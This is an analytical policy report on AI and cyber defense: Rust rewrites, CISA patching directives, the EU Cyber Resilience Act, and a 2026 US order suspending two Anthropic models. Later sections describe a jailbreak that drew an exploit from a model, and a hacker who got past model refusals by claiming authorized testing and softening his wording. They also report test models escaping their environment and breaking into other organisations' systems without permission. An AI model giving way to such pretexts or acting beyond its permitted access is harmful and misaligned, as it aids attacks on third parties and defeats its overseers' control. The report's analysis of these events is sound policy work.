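Incidents account for $24,000 of the estimated $27,000 cost of each flaw, so the savings depend mainly on the 0.5% incident rate and the $4.8 million cost per incident. Bradley and Sastry cite no source for the 0.5%. It looks reasonable for published flaws, since VulnCheck's tracker lists known attacks on two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities it attributes to Anthropic, or 0.45%. But the Great Refactor's savings apply the rate to every flaw in the code, including those nobody has found or published.

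The plan also treats each exploited flaw as one incident, which can greatly underestimate the damage. Its own example is Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. Bradley and Sastry report that Heartbleed affected at least half a million servers and cost at least $500 million to clean up, as much as 104 average incidents. If one exploited flaw in a hundred were that expensive, the average cost per flaw would double to nearly $10 million.

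The plan might also greatly overestimate the damage from some flaws, such as one that attackers use against ten small firms. In the British survey behind GovAI's estimate of cybercrime damages, the worst incident at each affected firm cost £8,260 on average, about 1/450 of $4.8 million.

| Assumption changed | Savings | Break-even price per line |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 billion | $20 |
| One exploited flaw in 100 costs $500 million | $3.8 billion | $38 |
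| Attackers exploit 0.05% of flaws | $400 million | $4 |
| Only one flaw in ten ever comes to light | $200 million | $2 |
| Only one in ten comes to light, and attackers exploit 0.05% of those | $40 million | 40 cents |

The savings fall below the plan's budget only in the last row. All the estimates assume that everyone installs the Rust versions and that attackers don't switch to other kinds of flaw. Such a switch would raise m in the formula for harm averted.

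### Why Android mostly left its old code alone

Android provides the best evidence that memory-safe languages reduce vulnerabilities in practice. Memory-safety flaws made up 76% of its vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, and their share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, so their share did not fall only because other flaws became more common.

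Vander Stoep counts one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust code, and Google fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with 1,000 for C and C++. One case is limited evidence, and people have had less time to search the newer Rust code. But even if five or six such flaws would normally be expected in that much Rust, the density would still be about 900 times lower than in C and C++. The exception for unsafe blocks, which contain about 4% of the Rust code, has not undone the benefit.

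Wallach describes Android's approach as incrementally rewriting sensitive code. Google replaced some old components, but Vander Stoep credits a strategy of preventing vulnerabilities in new code. This works because flaws are concentrated in recent code. People gradually find and fix the flaws in old code, even if nobody rewrites it.

A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the flaws in old code halve every h years and all new code is safe. After t years, the remaining share is

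(1/2)^(t/h)

Android's fall from 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities to 50 in five years would fit a half-life (h) of about 2.3 years if new code had added none. But Google's developers added much more C++ than Rust until 2022, so either old flaws disappeared faster or other protections helped.

A team with time to write 100,000 lines of Rust would prevent about 100 flaws, at Google's flaw density, by using them for new features it would otherwise have written in C++. If it used them to replace five-year-old C++, only about 22 flaws would be left to remove. The new features had to be written anyway, so choosing Rust for them adds little work, while a rewrite is entirely extra work.

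Choosing Rust may save money. Google's developers spend about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ changes, and they roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Teams may have chosen Rust for easier tasks, though Google compared changes of similar size by developers who often work in both languages.

A rewrite can also introduce logic errors, which Rust can't prevent and the $2 billion doesn't account for. Years of use have also removed many of these errors from an old library, and Hassnain's results show that a fresh translation can bring some back or add new ones.

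Many of the Great Refactor's targets are libraries that hardly change, and Android's approach does little for them. Old code may also be more dangerous than Android's history suggests, because AI can find flaws that people have missed for decades. The options for such libraries are to translate the code or to find and repair its flaws, and doing either makes the other less valuable.

### How soon a rewrite helps

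Even Google, which controls its own code and pays expert engineers, needed years to get these results. Independent projects also have to persuade others to adopt their work. Prossimo's *Four Years of Momentum* (2026) describes a nonprofit project to replace critical software with memory-safe versions. The project was still building its tools in 2023. Its version of sudo, which lets users run commands as an administrator, became the default in Ubuntu Linux in late 2025.

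Such delays can determine whether the Great Refactor pays off within a given period. Suppose the $2 billion in savings is spread evenly over 20 years, at $100 million a year once every library is in use. Suppose also that the project finishes libraries at a steady pace over five years, and that users take two more years to adopt each one. In the first five years, the average library is in use for 0.9 years, so the project saves $90 million and doesn't quite recover its cost. Over ten years, it saves $550 million.

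AI could shorten the first delay. If the project translated everything in one year, the savings in the first five years would rise to $250 million. Bradley and Sastry recognize that adoption is a bottleneck and budget for five people to help users switch.

The order of the work also matters. Wallach would start with parsers, the code that reads complicated data such as PDF files, because attackers can often choose what they read. He says hand-written parsers are arguably the source of 80% of catalogued vulnerabilities in C and C++. Parsers can also be relatively easy to translate. When the developers of the Ladybird browser began using AI to move to Rust, they started with the parser and related parts of its JavaScript engine, because these were fairly self-contained and had extensive tests (Willison (2026), in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*).

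Suppose parsers make up 10% of the Great Refactor's 100 million lines and account for 80% of the savings. Translating them would save up to $160 a line, compared with $4.40 for the rest. If the true savings are only a tenth of the published figure, these amounts fall to $16 and 44 cents. At the estimated cost of $1.81 a line, translating the parsers would still save more than it costs, but translating the other 90 million lines would not.

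## Ordering organizations to patch and to remove old devices: the US federal directives

Software rewritten in Rust can take years to reach users, but many attacks use flaws that already have a patch. In the United States, the cybersecurity agency CISA can issue binding operational directives that order federal civilian agencies to install such patches by a deadline and to disconnect devices that no longer receive patches. The directives don't apply to national security systems, some military systems or private companies.

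### What the directives require

CISA's *BOD 22-01*, issued in November 2021, created a public catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. CISA adds a flaw if it has an official number, there is reliable evidence of attacks, and owners have a clear remedy, such as a patch. Agencies had two weeks to fix flaws numbered in 2021 or later and six months for older ones. From 2022 CISA mostly gave them three weeks. CISA granted no waivers, so an agency that could not patch a machine in time had to take it off the network. But SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* reports that agencies faced no penalty for missing a deadline.

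The catalogue lists the flaws that agencies should patch first. It had about 1,500 entries in February 2026, while the full public list of vulnerabilities had more than 320,000, according to *Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region* (2026), a report by the credit-rating agency Moody's.

In February 2026 CISA issued BOD 26-02, a directive on edge devices, which are the routers, firewalls and similar equipment that connect an agency's network to the outside world. Once a manufacturer stops supporting such a device, any new flaw in it stays unpatched. A government fact sheet on the website of IC3, the FBI's internet crime center, warns that state-backed hackers use these devices to enter networks, stay there and steal data.

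Agencies had to install any available updates immediately, unless doing so would disrupt essential work, and list their unsupported devices within three months. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* reports that agencies have one year to remove devices whose support had already ended and 18 months to remove the rest. The first removals are due in February 2027, so there are no results yet.

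On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced the 2021 directive with BOD 26-04. In its notice, CISA (2026) warned that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and an attack. The new deadlines apply from 7 December 2026 and depend on whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether outsiders can reach the machine over a public network, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether they would gain total control of the software. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations of these four factors, five of which appear here.

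| In the catalogue | Publicly reachable | Automatable | Attacker's control | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| Yes | No | No | Partial | 14 days |
| No | No | Yes | Total | 60 days |
| No | No | No | Total | Next major upgrade |

The second row is a significant change because it sets a three-day deadline for a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited. An agency can extend that deadline to 60 days by taking the machine off the public internet, which moves it to the fourth row. This gives agencies a reason to expose fewer machines to the internet.

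### Why the best model matters less

None of these orders requires anyone to find new flaws. A patching deadline shortens the time a machine is exposed to a known attack. Removing a device does more, because it also eliminates the flaws that nobody has found. An attacker with a better AI model might find more flaws in an old router, but couldn't use them against an agency that has removed it.

Defenders can install a patch or remove an old router without a frontier model. Experts interviewed for Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* recommend that companies without access to the best models focus on basics such as access controls and vulnerability management.

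Better models still affect how much an order achieves, because they help attackers write exploits sooner. The effect can be estimated from Moody's finding that organizations take a median of 87 days to fix flaws in CISA's catalogue. If the unpatched share falls by a constant percentage each day, the average time to fix a flaw is about 126 days. The table compares this average with two deadlines, assuming that every owner complies and that patching proceeds evenly until the deadline.

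| Exploit ready | Average exposure with usual patching | With a 14-day deadline | With a 3-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 days after the patch | 88 days | 0 days | 0 days |
| 3 days after the patch | 123 days | 4 days | 0 days |
| Same day as the patch | 126 days | 7 days | 1.5 days |

Faster attackers make the 14-day order more valuable. It prevents 88 days of exposure per machine if the exploit is ready after 44 days, and about 119 days if it is ready immediately. Shortening the deadline from 14 days to three prevents only another four to six days of exposure.

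But those few days may be unusually dangerous. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on attacks that the security company Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026. If most attackers strike in the first week after disclosure, a day of exposure that week is more dangerous than one two months later, and the three-day deadline is worth more than the table suggests.

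Some attacks come too early for any patching deadline to prevent. CISA wrote in the 2021 directive that attackers used 42% of exploited flaws on the day of disclosure. Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security that VulnCheck's more recent count was lower, at 23% on or before that day in the first half of 2026, down from 29% in 2025. But these figures are based on the first known attack on each flaw. Most owners will not be among the first victims, so a quick patch can still protect them.

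### How long organizations take to patch

Published estimates of the typical delay range from about six weeks to six months.

| Source | What it measures | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bitsight, data from 2023 | Catalogued flaws visible from the internet, in a scan of over a million organizations | 175 days |
| Moody's, data up to February 2026 | Catalogued flaws visible from the internet, at about 9,500 organizations with credit ratings | 87 days |
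| Verizon, data from 2025 | Time to fix a catalogued flaw completely | 43 days |

The organizations in Moody's sample are probably larger and better run than the average organization in Bitsight's scan, so the fall from 175 to 87 days doesn't show that patching has become faster. In Verizon's figures, by contrast, the median rose by 11 days in a year. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that organizations completely fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. So the 43-day median presumably describes mainly the flaws that organizations finished fixing.

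Moody's figure attracted wide attention in October 2026, but Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, notes that the underlying data date from February. They predate Mythos and the surge in AI-discovered flaws that followed. Moody's counts the 87 days from when Bitsight's scanners first detect a flaw on a network, not from disclosure, as Poireault reports. Detection usually comes days or weeks after disclosure, so the full delay is longer.

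European organizations seem to patch no faster. The EU's cybersecurity agency found that 45% of the IT service providers it surveyed took more than three months to patch critical systems (Zorz, 2026, *EU cyber scores look healthy*). Such firms often run other organizations' systems, so one slow provider can leave many customers exposed.

A shorter median patching time may not mean fewer break-ins. Moody's found no clear relationship between how fast organizations typically patch and how often they suffer breaches. But sectors where more organizations had an exploited flaw open for at least 45 days suffered more breaches over the next two years. A company that patches 99 of its 100 machines in a day has a short median even if it never patches the last one. More than a quarter of the organizations in Moody's sample had a catalogued flaw that had been visible for over a year.

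Orders to list and remove devices address these forgotten machines directly. Moody's also found old exploited flaws at 78% of the tenth of organizations with the most internet-facing systems, but at 7.2% of those with the fewest. The number of machines could explain this gap even if both groups are equally careful. If every machine is equally likely to have such a flaw, an organization with a 7.2% chance of having at least one would have a 78% chance with twenty times as many machines. Disconnecting machines lowers that chance even if staff patch the remaining ones no faster.

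### Did the 2021 order make agencies faster?

The best available comparison is *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024), a study by the security-ratings company Bitsight. Organizations overall fixed 40% of catalogued flaws by CISA's deadline, and agencies under the directive were 63% more likely to meet it than other organizations. Since federal agencies make up a tiny part of the sample, the rate for other organizations is also roughly 40%, which implies a rate of about 65% for the agencies.

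If "63% more likely" refers to odds instead of probabilities, the agencies fixed only about 52% of the flaws by the deadline, even though the order was compulsory.

Edwards concludes that the directives are improving agencies' performance, but a difference between two groups cannot establish that. A 2019 directive had already set deadlines for fixing serious flaws on internet-facing federal systems, the kind Bitsight observes. CISA also scans agencies' systems regularly and tells them what to fix. Suppose agencies would have met 50% of the deadlines without the 2021 order. If they actually met 65%, the order accounts for 15 percentage points of the 25-point gap, but if they met 52%, it accounts for only two.

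Another bias works in the opposite direction. Many companies use the public catalogue voluntarily, and if it made them fix flaws faster too, comparing them with agencies hides part of the directive's benefit. Bitsight found that organizations took 175 days to fix half of their catalogued flaws and 621 days to fix half of the others. Some of that difference must be due to the publicity and severity of exploited flaws, which would have attracted attention even without a catalogue.

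CISA could use the new deadlines to collect better evidence. It could compare the change in agencies' patching times for flaws that move from a 14-day to a three-day deadline with the change for flaws whose deadline stays the same. Private companies patching the same flaws would provide a second comparison. The study would need data from inside the networks, because Bitsight could detect only about a fifth of the flaws in the catalogue in 2023 and sees few machines that are not connected directly to the internet.

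### What agencies pay to comply

The 2021 directive set deadlines without estimating what agencies would spend to meet them. Much of the cost is staff time, which the 2026 directive may reduce for ordinary flaws and increase for urgent ones. CISA found that at one large agency only 1% of vulnerabilities would have a three-day deadline, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

Suppose that agency has 10,000 flaws to fix and each takes an hour, so fixing them all separately takes 10,000 hours. Under the new rules, the 6,000 deferred flaws take almost no extra time because the upgrade removes them. Another 3,900 still take an hour each. If the remaining 100 are urgent and take ten hours each because staff have to work at night, the total is 4,900 hours. The new rules save labor as long as an urgent fix takes less than 61 hours.

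In the most serious cases, agencies also have to check whether intruders got in before the patch. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, lists the steps. Within two hours of a flaw entering the catalogue, the agency should decide whether it needs the check. Within a day, it should save evidence that would vanish when the machine loses power, install the patch and start containing any damage. A report is due within three days. If three analysts at $100 an hour each spend 36 hours on it, one check costs $10,800. A hundred agencies doing 20 checks a year would spend about $22 million a year.

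Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be common and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. If he is right, the 1% figure from one agency is a poor guide to the total cost.

Replacing edge devices costs more per machine. To illustrate with invented device numbers, suppose agencies replace 20,000 of them at $15,000 each, including installation, for a total of $300 million. Agencies would have replaced the devices eventually, so the extra cost of the order is only the cost of buying early, as it is for any such order. If a device normally lasts seven years and the order brings each purchase forward by two, the extra cost is two sevenths of the total, or about $86 million. At $4.8 million per incident, the average in the Great Refactor proposal, the order would pay for itself by preventing 18 incidents, or one for every 1,100 devices.

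Extending the federal rules to a hospital or factory could cost far more per device than applying them to an office network if the old devices support equipment that cannot work with newer ones. The organization might have to replace that equipment as well, or stop work while it tests the new connection.

### The European estimate for a wider mandate

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of most hardware and software that can connect to a network and is sold in the EU to design their products securely and provide security updates. In its 2022 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated compliance costs at up to €29 billion and savings from fewer incidents at €180–290 billion a year. One year's savings would be six to ten times the compliance cost.

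That ratio depends heavily on the estimate of total losses. The Commission's proposal put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at €5.5 trillion a year. The EU produces about a sixth of the world's output, so its proportional share would be about €917 billion. The predicted savings would be 20–32% of that share. GovAI's estimate of the worldwide cost, $500 billion, is less than a tenth of the Commission's figure.

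The table keeps the implied reduction of 20–32% and changes only the losses that the reduction applies to. For simplicity, it sets one euro equal to one dollar.

| Annual EU losses the law could reduce | Losses | Annual savings | Time to recover €29 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the Commission's worldwide total | €917 billion | €180–290 billion | 1–2 months |
| Share of GovAI's worldwide total | €83 billion | €17–27 billion | 13–21 months |
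| Share of GovAI's losses to businesses | €33 billion | €7–11 billion | 3–4 years |
| The part of those business losses that begins with an exploited vulnerability | €10 billion | €2–3 billion | 9–14 years |

The third row most closely matches the Commission's claim, which is about incidents affecting companies. The fourth row is probably too narrow, because secure design can also prevent break-ins through weak default passwords.

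Using the Commission's total for losses, the law would recover its cost within a year if it reduced losses by just over 3%. Using GovAI's figure for business losses, it would need to reduce them by 87% to recover its cost that quickly, and a 5% reduction would take about 17 years. If manufacturers had to spend €29 billion every year instead of once, the law would cost more than it saved in every row except the first.

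These sums omit benefits outside the EU. Manufacturers often sell the same product everywhere, so a safer router designed for Germany may also protect a business in Brazil. If every buyer worldwide benefited equally, the savings in the third row would rise to about €40–64 billion a year, enough to justify even an annual cost of €29 billion. The mandate may well be worthwhile, but this is much less certain than the official ratio of six to ten suggests.

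### Do the orders reach the weakest organizations?

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that much of the debate about AI and cyber defense overlooks "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install patches. Companies such as Google, by contrast, have the resources to search their own code with AI and deploy the fixes quickly. Only 32% of British businesses have a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% have adopted two-factor authentication.

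Organizations that neglect their defenses can be making a rational bet that they won't be attacked, because skilled attackers are scarce, fear arrest and have more vulnerable targets than they can attack. Suppose breaking into a small firm earns a criminal $3,000 on average and takes 40 hours of work worth $100 an hour. The attack costs $4,000, so the criminal leaves the firm alone. If AI reduces the work to four hours, the attack costs $400 and becomes profitable, even though the firm's defenses haven't changed.

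Murphy and Stone therefore expect many more attacks on firms that have so far escaped them. They also think matching today's best defenders would not be enough, since AI will let attackers exploit flaws sooner. The evidence for a surge is still limited. Rapid7 saw AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter of 2026 (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). But investigators cannot always tell whether an attacker used AI, and Murphy and Stone are predicting attacks that have only recently become cheap enough to attempt.

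If Murphy and Stone are right, CISA's directives protect the wrong organizations. Federal agencies have security staff and receive free scans, while a dentist's office or small manufacturer has neither and has not been ordered to patch. Extending the deadlines to such firms might accomplish little. A firm with a 3% chance each year of being inspected and fined $50,000 would have an expected penalty of $1,500 a year, much less than the salary of someone to install its patches.

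The orders also affect suppliers. The edge-device directive covers agencies' contracts for managed network hardware and for services that others host for them, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for federal use, requires providers to adopt matching patching rules by 7 December. A provider that uses the same systems for its private customers will probably patch those as well. A small firm can then benefit without employing security staff, although this doesn't protect old servers on the firm's own premises.

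The Cyber Resilience Act could cover that server's replacement, because it places duties on the manufacturer instead of the buyer. Automatic updates would help most, since they don't depend on the buyer noticing a warning. But such a law improves the equipment in use only slowly, as people replace old products. For the next few years, the least protected firms will mostly still be using products designed before the law applied.

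Deadlines can also displace more useful work. Suppose an agency must spend 20 hours patching a catalogued flaw on an isolated machine, which averts $1,000 of expected harm. Its staff could have spent those hours setting up two-factor authentication on a busy system and averted $10,000. A strict order makes them do the less valuable job first. This problem matters even more for small firms. Only about a quarter of incidents at companies with fewer than 1,000 employees involved an exploited vulnerability, according to Verizon data cited by Axios, so faster patching would not have stopped most of them.

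CISA's new directive reduces this problem by letting agencies postpone low-risk fixes, but it still gives isolated machines with catalogued flaws a deadline of 14 days or less. CISA's catalogue also omits many exploited flaws. VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws has about 5,000 entries, more than three times as many as CISA's, partly because it includes more WordPress plugins and discontinued devices. An organization that follows only CISA's catalogue could meet every deadline and still be open to attacks that VulnCheck has already recorded.

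Even an incomplete list of exploited flaws becomes more useful as AI finds more flaws. Garrity says the number of published vulnerabilities rose by about 45% in the first half of 2026, while the number known to be exploited rose by only 5–10%. Administrators who patch the exploited flaws first therefore have only slightly more to do at that stage, even though patching everything would take about 45% more work.

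## Withholding a model: the American export-control order of June 2026

Patching orders help agencies regardless of which AI model attackers have. A release restriction is meant to keep the best models away from attackers. The American government imposed one by letter in June 2026.

### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone.

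The letter did not explain the danger. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that other departments did not review the order, and that Kessler said the law did not require them to.

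Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the order could not have kept this particular capability from anyone.

On 26 June the government let a list of "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models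 (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

OpenAI accepted a milder restriction. At the government's request, it first offered GPT-5.6 to only about 20 government-approved companies (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). The preview began on 26 June, and the broad release followed on 9 July, after further government tests (Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*). OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, among others, and should not become the long-term default.

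### Is using a model an export?

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it needs a license to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis novel and uncertain. The department cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners from every country. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

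Under the export rules, giving a foreigner inside the United States access to controlled technology counts as an export only if that access "releases" the technology. Fable users send prompts and get answers without seeing the model's parameters. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The government's best reply is that access to a model may amount to release if a rival can copy much of the model through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. But the rules already exempt compiled programs from this kind of export, even though an expert can, with a lot of work, recover the source code from one. Lawfare was more sympathetic and called the legal framework at least "facially plausible". A legal-technology company sued on 23 June, a week before the government dropped the controls.

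R Street, a free-market think tank, objects on more practical grounds that export controls need physical chokepoints, such as a port where inspectors can stop a crate, and prompts don't pass through any. As a result, a rule aimed at foreigners cut off Americans too. The rule also cannot restrict a model that a company in Beijing publishes for anyone to download.

### What a delay is worth

A restriction averts harm only while attackers lack an equivalent model. If having the model would let them do a steady amount of extra harm, then

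harm averted ≈ D × a

where D is the delay in months and a is the extra harm per month. If a is 100 units and the delay is five months, the restriction averts 500 units.

The delay is worth more if it prompts defenders to do work they would otherwise have put off. If that work cuts the attackers' extra harm by 20% for a year after they get the model, it averts another 240 units.

Attacks may also come in a burst, in which case the value of a delay can depend entirely on how much defenders do in the meantime. Suppose attackers would break into 1,000 vulnerable firms within days of getting the model. A five-month delay averts 500 break-ins if half the firms repair their systems in time, but if none do, it only postpones all 1,000.

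Moody's median of 87 days to fix an exploited flaw gives a rough idea of how much that is. The table assumes that a patch exists on the first day and that the unpatched share shrinks at a constant rate.

| Delay | Share of machines patched by the end |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 11% |
| 19 days, the length of the June order | 14% |
| 4 months | 62% |
| 7 months | 82% |

Progress is much slower on flaws that still have to go through a maintainer. Maintainers had patched only one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic reported during Glasswing's first seven months.

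The June order therefore gave defenders little extra time and probably did little to hinder attackers. Mythos 5 was already limited to vetted partners, and the known way around Fable's safeguards gave attackers nothing new. The order could still have prevented harm if someone would otherwise have found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks most of the dangerous abilities at once. If there was a 2% chance of that during the nineteen days, and the discovery would have come halfway through on average, the order prevented the equivalent of about five hours of unrestricted access for attackers.

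The order's main benefit may have been the bargaining power it gave the government. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they ignore the voluntary process for testing models before release. Anthropic promised to expand the government's early access to its models and safeguards, and to monitor reported jailbreaks around the clock. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common severity scale for jailbreaks. But Anthropic had already been working with officials on such matters for weeks, so the order accounts for only part of this.

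### How far open-weight models trail

A restriction can delay access to a capability only until someone publishes an equivalent open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. After that, nobody can withdraw the capability, and users can remove any safeguards the model has.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this gap in July 2026. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks, such as analyzing a program or writing an exploit, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

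AISI also tested models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It gives the network result less weight because it has fewer such tests, and the simulated network has no defenders.

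The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. When a delay ends, attackers may therefore pay less for the capability than the first defenders did.

AISI warned that the gap might not stay this small. Its measurements compared open-weight models with closed ones released up to February, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. For a time, open-weight models seemed to remain below that level. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July. CAISI (2026) reports that it scored 32% on 41 exploit-writing tasks based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3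 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, though it completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

By November open-weight models had made the jump too. Moonshot AI published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro that month, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security.

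| Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, on short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 on short tasks, Opus 4.5 on simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | The closed frontier on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5, on three simulated networks | 4–5 months |

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, is the source of the GLM-5.3 figure and uses a different set of tests. Z.ai itself held back that model's parameters for two weeks in August because of its hacking ability, to test it and strengthen its safeguards (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Such a pause gives defenders some warning, but users can remove the added safeguards once they have the parameters.

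If the American government had kept Mythos 5 off the market indefinitely, attackers would have had something similar after about five months. D for this model is therefore at most about five months.

Restricting every new model would keep attackers some time behind the best closed models, because those models also keep improving. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network with no deliberately planted route in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of the model OpenAI had briefly held back in June, never did. Attackers with Kimi K3.1 Pro are still behind that level. But the models already available may be enough to rob a poorly defended firm.

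### Theft, copying and deception

Attackers don't have to wait for an open-weight release. They might steal the model, copy it through distillation or persuade it to help them.

The risk of theft shortens the expected delay. If the chance of theft is constant at a rate of λ per month, and an open-weight equivalent will appear after L months, the expected delay is

(1 − e^(−λL)) / λ

If L is five months, a hypothetical theft rate of 5% a month reduces the expected delay to 4.4 months, and a hypothetical rate of 20% reduces it to 3.2. A spy agency that steals the model may keep it secret, which would end the delay for that agency but not for ordinary criminals.

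Distillation could shorten L. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to the claim. If the claim is true, limiting foreign access could slow the development of open-weight models. That would be a much better reason for the June order than the Amazon jailbreak, although nineteen days would not have slowed development much.

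Persuading a model takes the least skill. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies, telling the models he was doing authorized security testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by wording the request less aggressively. Those models had weaker safeguards than Fable, but Uren's point applies to any model. A criminal and a paid tester can make the same request, and the text alone often doesn't show who sent it.

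A release restriction also doesn't prevent harm from models that their makers are still testing. In July, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Aspen Digital, a policy program that reviewed the year's events, reports that Anthropic then checked its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organizations' systems without permission.

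### What restrictions cost defenders

The government spends almost nothing to send a letter, so nearly all the burden falls on users. Gizmodo describes a letter of complaint, which said the ban kept American security professionals from using the models for defense. Some American organizations got Mythos 5 back after two weeks, while the public waited nineteen days for Fable.

Defenders lost less than those dates suggest, because Anthropic's other models kept working. They lost only the difference between Fable or Mythos 5 and the next best model. Losing that for nineteen days probably mattered little in open-source repair, because thousands of findings were already waiting for someone to check or fix them. It mattered more to companies that repair their own code quickly, and it could have mattered most to a company under attack.

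Hugging Face was in that position a few weeks later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruding agents left a log of more than 17,000 events. The security team wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack, which meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code. The commercial models' safeguards blocked those requests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* says these models included Claude Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours a job that would usually take days.

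The June order did not cause these refusals, since the government had lifted it and the safeguards were the companies' own. But to get Fable back on the market, Anthropic had added a classifier that, by its own account, flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic also deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin of safety.

That margin can be costly because attackers send so few of the requests. Suppose Fable receives a million security requests a week, one in 1,000 of them from an attacker, and the classifier blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. It then blocks 990 harmful requests and 49,950 harmless ones, or about 50 harmless requests for each harmful one. If each mistaken block wastes $15 of someone's time, stopping one harmful request costs about $750. That may be worth paying to stop a request that would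 have led to a break-in, but not if the attacker then sends the same request to GLM-5.2.

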